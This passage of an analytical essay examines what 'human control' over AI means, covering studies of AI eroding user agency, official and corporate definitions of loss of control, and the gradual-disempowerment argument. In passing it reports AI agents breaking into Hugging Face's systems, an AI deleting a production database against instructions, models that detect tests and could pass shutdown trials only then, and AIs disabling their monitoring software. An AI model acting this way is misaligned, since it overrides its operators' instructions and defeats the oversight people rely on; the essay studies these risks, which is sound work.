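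- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking is responsiveness to reasons, not to whatever people happen to want. If a late passenger wants to race past a school and the car slows down, it goes against the passenger's wish but still tracks a reason that its designers, and probably the passenger on a calmer day, would accept.

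Tracing is closer to authorship because it connects what the system does to a human mind. But it is much easier to satisfy, because one suitable person is enough, and that person need not have chosen the particular outcome. If the engineer who built the mind-reading AI understands it thoroughly and takes responsibility for it, and the towns' wishes are reasonable, the AI passes both tests even though no town has decided anything. That may be acceptable for a car, since passengers don't need to have authored its braking. But a society governs itself only if its decisions trace back to the people they govern.

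### Wishes that an AI has shaped

So far the AI has not tried to change what the towns want. Suppose it first talks to the towns until all five want the same thing, and then does it. Each town's success rises from 0.6875 to 1, the highest possible score. The outcome remains responsive, because the AI would act differently if the towns wanted something else. But the AI now influences what they want, so it can choose the outcome and still satisfy their wishes.

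The sociologist Steven Lukes described this kind of power among humans in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective use of power may be to prevent people from having grievances by shaping what they believe and want. Barry's definitions don't cover this because they start from what people want. Lukes and Haglund give an example from the writer Thomas Frank, who reported that American politicians often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained by far the most. If a farmer supported repeal for this reason and got it, that would count as a success under Barry's definitions. Lukes and Haglund add that nobody has to intend the effect. For example, news companies can narrow the range of opinions people encounter just by looking for advertisers.

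This argument is risky because somebody has to say what people's real interests are. The farmer might have known exactly who would gain and opposed inheritance taxes anyway. A critic who blames manipulation for every wish they dislike isn't treating people as authors either.

Another approach examines how the wish arose. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it. If an AI shows a smoker good evidence about lung cancer and the smoker decides to quit, the new desire would normally pass this test. If it makes someone want a holiday by falsely claiming that only two rooms are left, the desire would probably fail. The test is less reliable when the AI has also influenced what the person thinks about persuasion, since they might then approve of almost anything it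 did to them.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an intent-aligned AI will tend to shape its principal's wishes even if it never lies or seeks power. Such an AI looks for actions that people will approve of. People's approval depends partly on their earlier dealings with AI, and simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones. So an AI that aims only for approval will tend, over time, to simplify what people want. Mitelut and colleagues think people would be slow to notice, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

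They illustrate parts of the argument with three simulations, each with 10,000 steps. In the first, a simulated human chooses at random among four actions that are equally good in the long run:

| Reward when the action succeeds | Chance of success | Average reward | Share of the time the AI ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

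The AI observes the rewards and keeps updating its estimate of each action's value. The human is indifferent between the actions, so an unbiased AI would rank each one best a quarter of the time. Averaged over ten runs, the AI's rankings had the biases shown in the last column, because recent wins and losses moved its estimates up and down more for some actions than for others.

In the second simulation there was no AI, and the value the human placed on each of four actions drifted at random, but the human kept choosing all four at similar rates. The third simulation added an AI that recommended the action it rated most valuable and slightly raised the human's valuation of that action. This influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random ones, but by the end the human chose a single action nearly all the time. Giving the AI only the human's original values reduced the effect but did not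 prevent it.

Such a weak push can matter partly because it always goes in the same direction, while random steps mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value has typically moved by about √10,000 = 100. A push of 0.005 per step adds up to 50 over the same period, and after 40,000 steps it would match the typical random drift. The simulation also has feedback, because an action that gains value is more likely to be recommended again.

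The simulated human collected more reward with the AI than without it. Someone who judged the AI only by outcomes, as measured by the human's current values, would have to call it a success.

These very simple models show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would. Mitelut and colleagues built the AI's influence on values into the third simulation, so the result can't establish that a real AI would acquire such influence or use it this way. Unlike the simulated human, real people get bored, ask friends and become suspicious of advice, though it's unclear how much this protects them against a system much better at persuasion than they are.

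A reader of the LessWrong summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* raised the more basic objection that people want to keep a range of good options, so an AI that really learned human values would learn to preserve those options. The reply was that human values are flexible, and that an AI which treats agency as one value among many will trade it away for others. This reply has some force against an AI that aims for approval at each moment, but less against one that gives weight to its principal's present wish not to be manipulated.

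Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems protect agency separately. They measure a person's agency by adding up the value of the goals available to that person, accounting for whether the person could achieve them. A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal outweigh the complete loss of another, so when a goal loses value, they multiply its remaining value by a penalty factor. As written, the formula doesn't fix the problem. If a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and wipes out the other, the total still rises from 10 to 12, because the penalty multiplies 0. Subtracting the lost value instead would give 12 − 5 = 7, which is less than 10, so the action would count as harmful.

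Even a corrected formula would protect people's options but not their authorship of the outcome. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, rather than humans, will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve human agency. People might then have plenty of good options that an AI had selected for them, but no part in deciding what counted as good.

### A study of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, for signs that people were losing their own judgement. The conversations came from a week in December 2025, and AI models read them to protect users' privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings in a test set were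 within one level of a human's.

The study's definition of disempowerment differs from the loss of resources or influence. Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One conversation seldom reveals somebody's values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause such distortions. Anthropic summarised the severe cases as follows:

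| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion that people are conspiring against them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on the chatbot for moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

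Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed distortion of value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, and regretted it at once. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." The chatbot had given these users what they asked for, and they had pressed send themselves, but they did not recognise the words as their own.

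The chatbot rarely pressured users. They asked it what to do or asked it to write their messages, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgement, but still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

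This matters because companies often use people's ratings to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers the model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The result falls short of Mitelut and colleagues' prediction that seeking approval will erode agency, but it also gives no reason to expect approval to protect agency.

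Distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The study could not identify the cause, which might be a change in the chatbot, in its users or in which users rated conversations. It covered one company's product and analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not follow the same person over several months.

The study doesn't measure the loss of authorship itself. Under its definition, someone who let a chatbot make every decision would not be disempowered if their life fitted their values perfectly as a result. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. A patient depends on a doctor for information and treatment, which could lead to harm, but doesn't if the doctor does what the patient would consider best.

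### Whether only outcomes matter

The doctor example is the best argument for caring only about outcomes. Sick people often want somebody else to decide. In a Canadian survey published in 1992, Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan found that 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted their doctors to choose the treatment, while 64% of members of the general public thought they would want to choose it themselves if they got cancer. Healthy people may overestimate how much they would value making decisions when the stakes are high and somebody else knows better. If an AI knew better about nearly everything, people might gladly let it make decisions in the rest of their lives too.

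Defenders of authorship can reply that the patient has decided a lot. The patient chose to see a doctor, can get a second opinion, and in most countries can refuse treatment. The patient also sets the goal. A doctor can estimate that chemotherapy will add four months of life, but whether four months are worth the nausea depends on what the patient cares about. The patient can therefore defer to the doctor about means and still be the author of the treatment.

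This reply works only while the patient can still change course, so it supports keeping control in reserve as much as it supports authorship. To isolate authorship, we have to imagine an AI that never makes mistakes and always does what people would want, so that nobody ever has a reason to overrule it. Whether anything is missing then seems to depend on the activity. If the AI sets the pressure in the water pipes, nothing is missing. If it writes a wedding speech, something may be missing even if the speaker would have chosen every word after a month's work, because the guests want to hear what the speaker came up with. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accommodate this by counting "the speaker wrote it" as part of the outcome, but this concedes that authorship matters, since an AI can't deliver that outcome on the speaker's behalf.

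People disagree about whether the direction of a society is more like water pressure, where only the result matters, or more like a speech, where it also matters who wrote it. The writer Scott Alexander leans towards the first view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Ruxandra Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, found that many people there regard such a handover as one of the better futures available. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and that it was much better than everyone dying.

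Teslo finds this future close to a dystopia even if people live in comfort, because they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. This objection doesn't depend on authorship, and even somebody who cared only about outcomes should share it. If people can't verify that an AI is fully aligned, Alexander's condition isn't met.

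Consent could answer part of the objection. If humanity chose the handover in a fair vote, the people who voted would be its joint authors, as patients are when they decide to leave everything to the surgeon. But a patient can make decisions again after the operation, while a permanent handover would leave humanity no such chance. It would also bind people not yet born at the time of the vote. Thomas Jefferson raised the same problem about constitutions in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that no generation has the right to bind the next and suggesting that every law should expire after 19 years.

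## What official definitions and company pledges promise

If humanity voted to hand its future to a trusted AI, whether it had lost control would depend on the definition used. Under the European Union's guidance for AI developers, humans would still be in control if they could reliably direct, modify and shut down the AI, even if only a few engineers could do all three. Under a definition from research on existential risk, the answer would depend on whether humanity could realistically regain its influence.

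### Directing, modifying or shutting down a model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies to models that carry "systemic risk". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the final version identifies four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and loss of human control over AI.

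The Code's drafters define the last of these as the risk that humans will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the full definition, which also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The list covers only how a model behaves or develops, so it excludes cases such as a general using an obedient model to seize a country.

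The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. Someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk can normally do neither, so one could read the Code as requiring humans to lose all three abilities. On that reading, a model that ignored its instructions would still be under control if its developer could switch it off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, assume that losing one ability is enough. On their reading, loss of control is arguably happening already. They mention an AI that wiped a company's entire production database even though it had been told to change nothing.

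A newer definition has the same structure. In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly, published a brief on an incident from that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines control as lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. "Constrain" applies to an agent that leaves the environment it is supposed to work in, even if its developers can still modify it afterwards.

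People did stop the agents, but nobody had reliably constrained them. The incident was a loss of control if losing one of the three abilities is enough, but not if humans must lose all three.

### Outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sets a much stricter standard for loss of control. In its scenarios, AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", and people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the database deletion meets that standard.

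The 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control" instead of the phrase about cost. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The new wording covers such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The new wording still gives no figure for an extreme cost and doesn't specify who would have to bear it.

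The revision kept the word "anyone", so machines under even one person's control don't meet the definition. Nathan Reeves, the fictional official who seizes the White House with robots, commands all of them, so his coup isn't a loss of control in this sense. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years wouldn't be one either, as long as the machines kept obeying the dictator.

A footnote further limits the report's loss of control section to active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling the software that monitors them. It excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Barrett and colleagues describe the passive form as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. The Uber safety driver who was looking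 at a phone is a small example, since the car had done nothing to stop the driver from braking.

The footnote refers readers to the report's section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. That section mostly concerns individuals, such as users who trust a machine's answer too readily or grow attached to a chatbot. It says such effects could add up across a whole society, but calls this possibility highly speculative. The report's assessment of loss of control therefore covers only the active form.

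*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws the boundary more widely, including both "passively ceding control" and cases where AI systems undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. It also allows for people who deliberately release a highly independent AI. But the active and passive forms together don't cover everything that could go wrong. Reeves pays close attention to his robots, and they never resist him. In the five-town example, the AIs are obedient and the towns know exactly what they are doing, yet every town ends up at −2.

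### Measuring loss of control in dollars

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tried to make these definitions usable for officials. They classify events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" is a minor event that is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though this may take a lot of resources. "Strict" loss of control has the highest possible severity and persistence, as human extinction would.

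They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost, and four of those were about extinction. They then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds roughly 7 points. Deviations end at about $1.4 billion, which scores about 62 (100 × 9.15 / 14.74, using the base-10 logarithms of the two costs). That threshold is adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

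The formula doesn't work well when people lose influence while growing richer. In the earlier example, humans' share of a growing economy falls to 10%, but their wealth still doubles. There is then no economic loss to enter into the formula, however little influence people have left.

Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to separate them. Every scenario on their graph therefore has two equal scores. The graph can't represent a comfortable but irreversible handover to AI, which would be mild in economic terms but as persistent as possible. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure and invite others to refine it. They exclude human disempowerment from the start because it is so uncertain, so its absence from the graph is not evidence that it is unlikely or harmless.

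### Permanent disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment, an outcome the dollar scale does not capture, as humanity's permanent loss of "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory" and of any realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen while people survive and prosper.

Handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently. They may still have the right to overrule it, other systems to replace it with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these still offers a realistic way to regain control. A right that nobody can enforce does not offer one, and arguably neither does a switch that people could press only if billions of them acted at once.

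This definition covers far more of what people fear than the European one, but it is much harder to apply. An observer would have to know that recovery will never come, which may be clear only long after anyone could have acted on it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge a similar problem with their own notation. They write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), but explain that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a growing gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate.

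"Humanity" is also undefined. A world in which one family ruled forever through obedient machines would fit the definition only if "humanity" means people in general.

### What company leaders have promised

In early November 2026 Sam Altman wrote on X that "people should always be in control of the future". He added in the same post that people shouldn't "cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, 2026). He also opposed a future in which people only do tasks that AI systems choose to reward.

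In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) replied that this future had already arrived. Many industries now reward whoever uses AI most and best. Programmers can refuse to use AI tools, but O'Shei says they will be fired because, with rare exceptions, their colleagues will outperform them.

O'Shei offers no figures. The manager who fires the programmer is still human, so Altman could fairly answer that no AI decided anything. But if every firm adopts the tools because its rivals have, the managers may be like the five towns, each making its own choice while nobody chooses the overall result. Altman's sentence doesn't make clear whether that would count as people being in control.

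The word "cede" has a similar gap. To cede control is to give it up, and a society that came to depend on AI one convenient step at a time might never do anything that looked like giving up control. The promise that people will always be in control is broader, because losing control in any way would break it.

Altman and Greg Brockman go further in an essay published on 30 November. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their pledge never to build superintelligence "in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future". They think every leading AI company should be willing to make the same pledge. They write that even if AI were perfectly aligned, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to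 show that their safeguards work before passing each limit.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". He didn't specify whose confidence would count, or whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI's help. If they do, every improvement in AI could raise the limits on AI.

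OpenAI's essay mentions "individual agency" and freedom alongside humanity's control, so it evidently calls for more than control by a few people. It also credits commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition can do both, but it also pushes every competitor to draw heavily on shared resources.

Marshall (2026), in the *Time* essay *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that "key decision-making across global society could be transferred from humans to machines". The warning is about who makes decisions, but sovereignty usually means having the final say, which a people can keep while others govern. Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Cive* (1642) that a people who elect a king for a limited time remain sovereign, like a sleeping monarch, provided they have arranged to meet again. By that standard, handing decisions to machines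 would end human sovereignty only if people had no way to reconvene and take those decisions back.

### The wording compared

For each text, the table lists the thing to be controlled, then answers to the four questions based only on the quoted wording. "Unstated" means the wording is compatible with either answer.

| Text | Control of what? | By whom? | Share or steering? | Exercised or in reserve? | Outcome or authorship? | What is left unsaid |
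|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice | One model | "Humans" | Steering, but only of the model | Reserve | Unstated | Which humans, and how reliably |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more AI systems | "Anyone" | Unstated | Both | Unstated | Whether rule by a few is acceptable |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced AI systems | Humans | Unstated | Both | Unstated | Which humans |
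| UN Scientific Panel on AI | One autonomous AI system | "Humans" | Steering, but only of the system | Reserve | Unstated | Which humans, and how reliably |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm from AI | Whoever could interrupt it | Neither | Reserve | Outcome, in dollars | Lost influence that costs nothing |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Civilisation's long-term course | "Humanity" | Unstated | Both | Unstated | Whether a few rulers count as humanity |
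| Altman, early November 2026 | "The future" | "People" | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Which people, and which decisions |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | "The future" | "People", "humanity" and individuals | Unstated | Unstated | Partly authorship ("individual agency") | How to divide control between individuals and humanity |
| Marshall | "Key decision-making" | "Humans" | Unstated | Exercised | Authorship | Which humans, and whether they could take decisions back |

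Some of these classifications are debatable. "Meaningful influence" over civilisation's course could mean a large share of the influence or an ability to steer. Sienicki and Sienicki's examples of what people might retain, such as institutions that can revise an arrangement, suggest an ability to steer. The European wording counts as reserve control because it concerns an ability, and an engineer can have that ability without ever using it.

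Most of the texts treat loss of control as a danger because of what it might lead to. Barrett and colleagues cite one exception, a 2025 work by Gomez that treats losing control of an AI as a psychological harm in itself. That is closer to a concern for authorship, but it is about how people feel rather than whether their decisions shape the result.

### A world that meets the European test

Suppose one company's models do almost all the world's work and also run its hospitals, courts and police. Forty engineers look after the models, which carry out every instruction the engineers give. The engineers retrain the models each month, and the changes always take effect. Every Sunday the engineers switch off a tenth of the models, chosen at random, and none has ever resisted.

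The engineers can reliably direct, modify and shut down these models, so there is no loss of control in the Code's sense under either reading of "or". But the engineers make up one person in 200 million, and the other eight billion people can't vote on what the models do, take the company to an independent court or buy from a competitor.

The models might also avoid the other three risks the Code identifies, because they wouldn't need to build weapons for anyone or attack any computers, and the company wouldn't need to manipulate people who can't affect its decisions. Early drafts of the Code listed violations of fundamental rights among the main systemic risks, but Gilbert + Tobin report that the third draft moved them to a secondary category, which developers need to address only if they find such a risk. The company would be breaking many other laws, but there might be no courts left to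 enforce them.

Now suppose the engineers have to follow instructions from a world parliament that everyone helps to elect. This is an enormous change for most people, but under the European definition nothing has changed, because humans can direct, modify and shut down the models just as they could before.

The other definitions lead to different conclusions about the original world. It passes the Safety Report's test because the models are not outside anyone's control. If its economy is booming, it doesn't even count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, it is permanent disempowerment if "humanity" means people in general and they have no realistic way out. It clearly conflicts with the individual agency that OpenAI wants to preserve, and with Altman's warning at the UN in September 2026 against concentrating the power of advanced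 AI in a few companies or countries.

The reverse mismatch can also occur. Suppose a country holds a fair referendum and votes to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can shut down every copy, so a democratic decision has removed an ability that the Code is meant to protect. A defender of the decision could reply that each user can still switch off their own copy. The definition refers to "a model" without specifying whether that means one running copy or all of them.

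### Why a regulator might want a narrow definition

The Code applies to developers, who can't know everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model. According to Gilbert + Tobin, its drafters gave this as their reason for moving fundamental rights out of the main list. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the distribution of power in society. A developer can test whether its model obeys a shutdown command, but testing the model won't show whether a government will use it to abolish elections.

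Testers can also measure how reliably a model obeys shutdown orders. If it obeys 3,000 orders without a failure, and the trials are independent, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. No number of trials on one model could show that people will remain in control of the future, because that also depends on what other companies, governments and voters do.

Even the narrow test is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise when they are being tested. A model that shut down only when it detected a test could pass all 3,000 trials, so the confidence figure would mean little without evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

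Legal duties also need a clear definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues explain that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the safety incidents that leading developers should identify and report, so developers have to be able to recognise it. But the definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is very broad. It includes any scenario in which an AI system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", as Air Canada's chatbot did when it promised the wrong discount. Officials who received thousands of reports of such incidents might overlook one about a system copying itself to other computers. Stix and colleagues worry about such false alarms and the scepticism they would cause.

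*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* defends the Safety Report's high threshold on similar grounds. It argues that catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response, so a definition limited to them helps emergency planners.

These are good reasons for a narrow test, but such a test doesn't assess society as a whole. Barrett and colleagues study control as safety engineers do, by modelling a whole system of people and machines. They emphasise that such a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. So far they have analysed only a simple arrangement and have yet to deal fully with systems with many AI agents or no single controller. The five towns have both features. A regulator could certify all five AIs under the European wording without learning anything about the water level.

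Company leaders have less excuse for vagueness, since nobody required them to make promises about the whole future. They can also make promises that outsiders could check. Landymore reports that on the day OpenAI published its essay, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. An auditor with access to the company's records could check the dates, but the delay guarantees very little about whether humans remain in control.

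Altman proposed something between the two at the UN in September, when he said that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. Outsiders could examine such a case and reject it. But they would first have to agree on what "human control" means, because the company with forty engineers could make a strong case under the European definition.

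## The argument that humans lose control even if AI is aligned

In the world run by forty engineers, a few people keep control because their models obey them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose control even if every AI system does what its operator wants, without anyone seizing power and without any AI seeking it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
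2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. AI removes the need for human labour and thought, which weakens both kinds of influence.
4. The systems drift away from what people want, and AI speeds up the drift wherever harming people already pays.
5. Drift in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies lobby governments.
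6. People end up disempowered, meaning "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate their implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without them.

### Why societies might stop serving people they don't need

People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, wages would mostly disappear, and unless governments replaced that income, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that required humans to supervise every decision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up their replacement.

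Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would resemble today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud says governments can tolerate protest partly because most people are busy. He thinks even a democratic government would have to restrict protest to survive if 30% or 40% of the population had all day to block roads.

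Customs and ideas have so far relied on people to pass them on, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. A small early example is Sydney, an erratic persona that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

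Fixing a problem in one system can make problems in another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying things, but they would depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer need them.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes the first step. It questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. This weakens the claim that people have a lot to lose. But even in a very badly run country, a ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. If that restraint depends on needing people, AI could remove it whether or not societies served people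 well before.

### Earlier versions

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. For example, police reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and people's wealth grows on paper while they lose effective control over resources. It also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which could end in a sudden collapse. Christiano assumes in both scenarios that nobody has solved intent alignment, so they support the idea of a gradual loss of control but not the claim that it could happen with aligned AI.

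Andrew Critch came closer to that claim in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In Critch's main story, companies automate their management one after another and increasingly trade with other automated companies, because humans are too slow. Shareholders get rich at first. Eventually the companies supply each other with everything they need, and their activity uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch emphasises that no particular company is essential, because if one slows down, another takes its place. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

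Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from companies to states and cultures and argue that people can't count on any one of them to correct the others.

### From satisfied wishes to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment in a footnote as the degree to which a system "satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". They apply this definition to both societies and AI. But they define disempowerment in terms of resources and influence, so their argument changes subject twice. They begin with people's influence, infer that people will get less of what they want, and conclude that people will have no influence.

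As the five towns illustrate, people can get what they want or fail to get it, whether they have all the influence or none. So how well economies and governments serve people doesn't show whether people have lost their influence.

The footnote also makes the phrase "even if AI is aligned" ambiguous. If AI satisfied what humanity collectively wanted, people would have little reason to complain about the results. Kulveit accepts this in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument is meant to hold for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but not for AI that carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. A LessWrong reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* still found it hard to tell whether Kulveit and colleagues think that many people would never get an AI aligned with them, or that it wouldn't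 be enough even if everyone did.

### Three versions of the argument

The argument is easier to judge if "control" means the same thing throughout. Each version below assumes that every AI is intent-aligned with the person or organisation that operates it.

| Version | What humans lose | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Influence share | Most of their share of influence | AI systems, and not other humans, gain what workers lose |
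| Steering | The ability to set society's course | The humans who still hold power can't agree on a course, and none can afford to hold back alone |
| Satisfied wishes | Much of what they want | Institutions that don't need people stop providing for them, and people's own wealth and AIs don't make up for it |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) illustrates the premise about influence share with an economic model of a future in which production no longer needs human thought. If humans own the AI companies, they receive the income from AI, but if the AI keeps this income, the human economy shrinks towards zero as a share of the total and people gain nothing from the faster growth. The technology can be equally capable in both cases, so humans' share depends on who receives the income.

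Even a small income could let AI systems increase their share of wealth, because they might invest all of it while humans spend most of theirs. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts they would have much left to invest. People can build more computers quickly, so competition between AI workers should push their pay down to what it costs to run them. A critic replied that companies face competition too, yet some still earn more than their costs and grow.

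In most countries today, AI systems can't legally own anything. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots becoming legal persons in 2030, joining unions and eventually outnumbering humans as consumers and voters. Governments could refuse to allow this. Kulveit's *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026) criticises economists for assuming that only humans consume. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending on those goals would also count as consumption. But an AI that spends money on its own goals is hard to describe as intent-aligned with anyone. The influence version of the argument therefore comes close to dropping the assumption that AI is aligned, unless the AI serves an organisation that no human controls.

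In the steering version of the argument, humans could own every machine and still lose control. Duvenaud expects voters to elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, but he expects those politicians to break their promises because they can't let their countries fall behind. One of his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a deal that leaders might knowingly accept, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI takes over their domain and does as it likes. As more leaders take such deals, it becomes harder for the others to compete without one.

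The drift could begin while people still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person involved in all of it.

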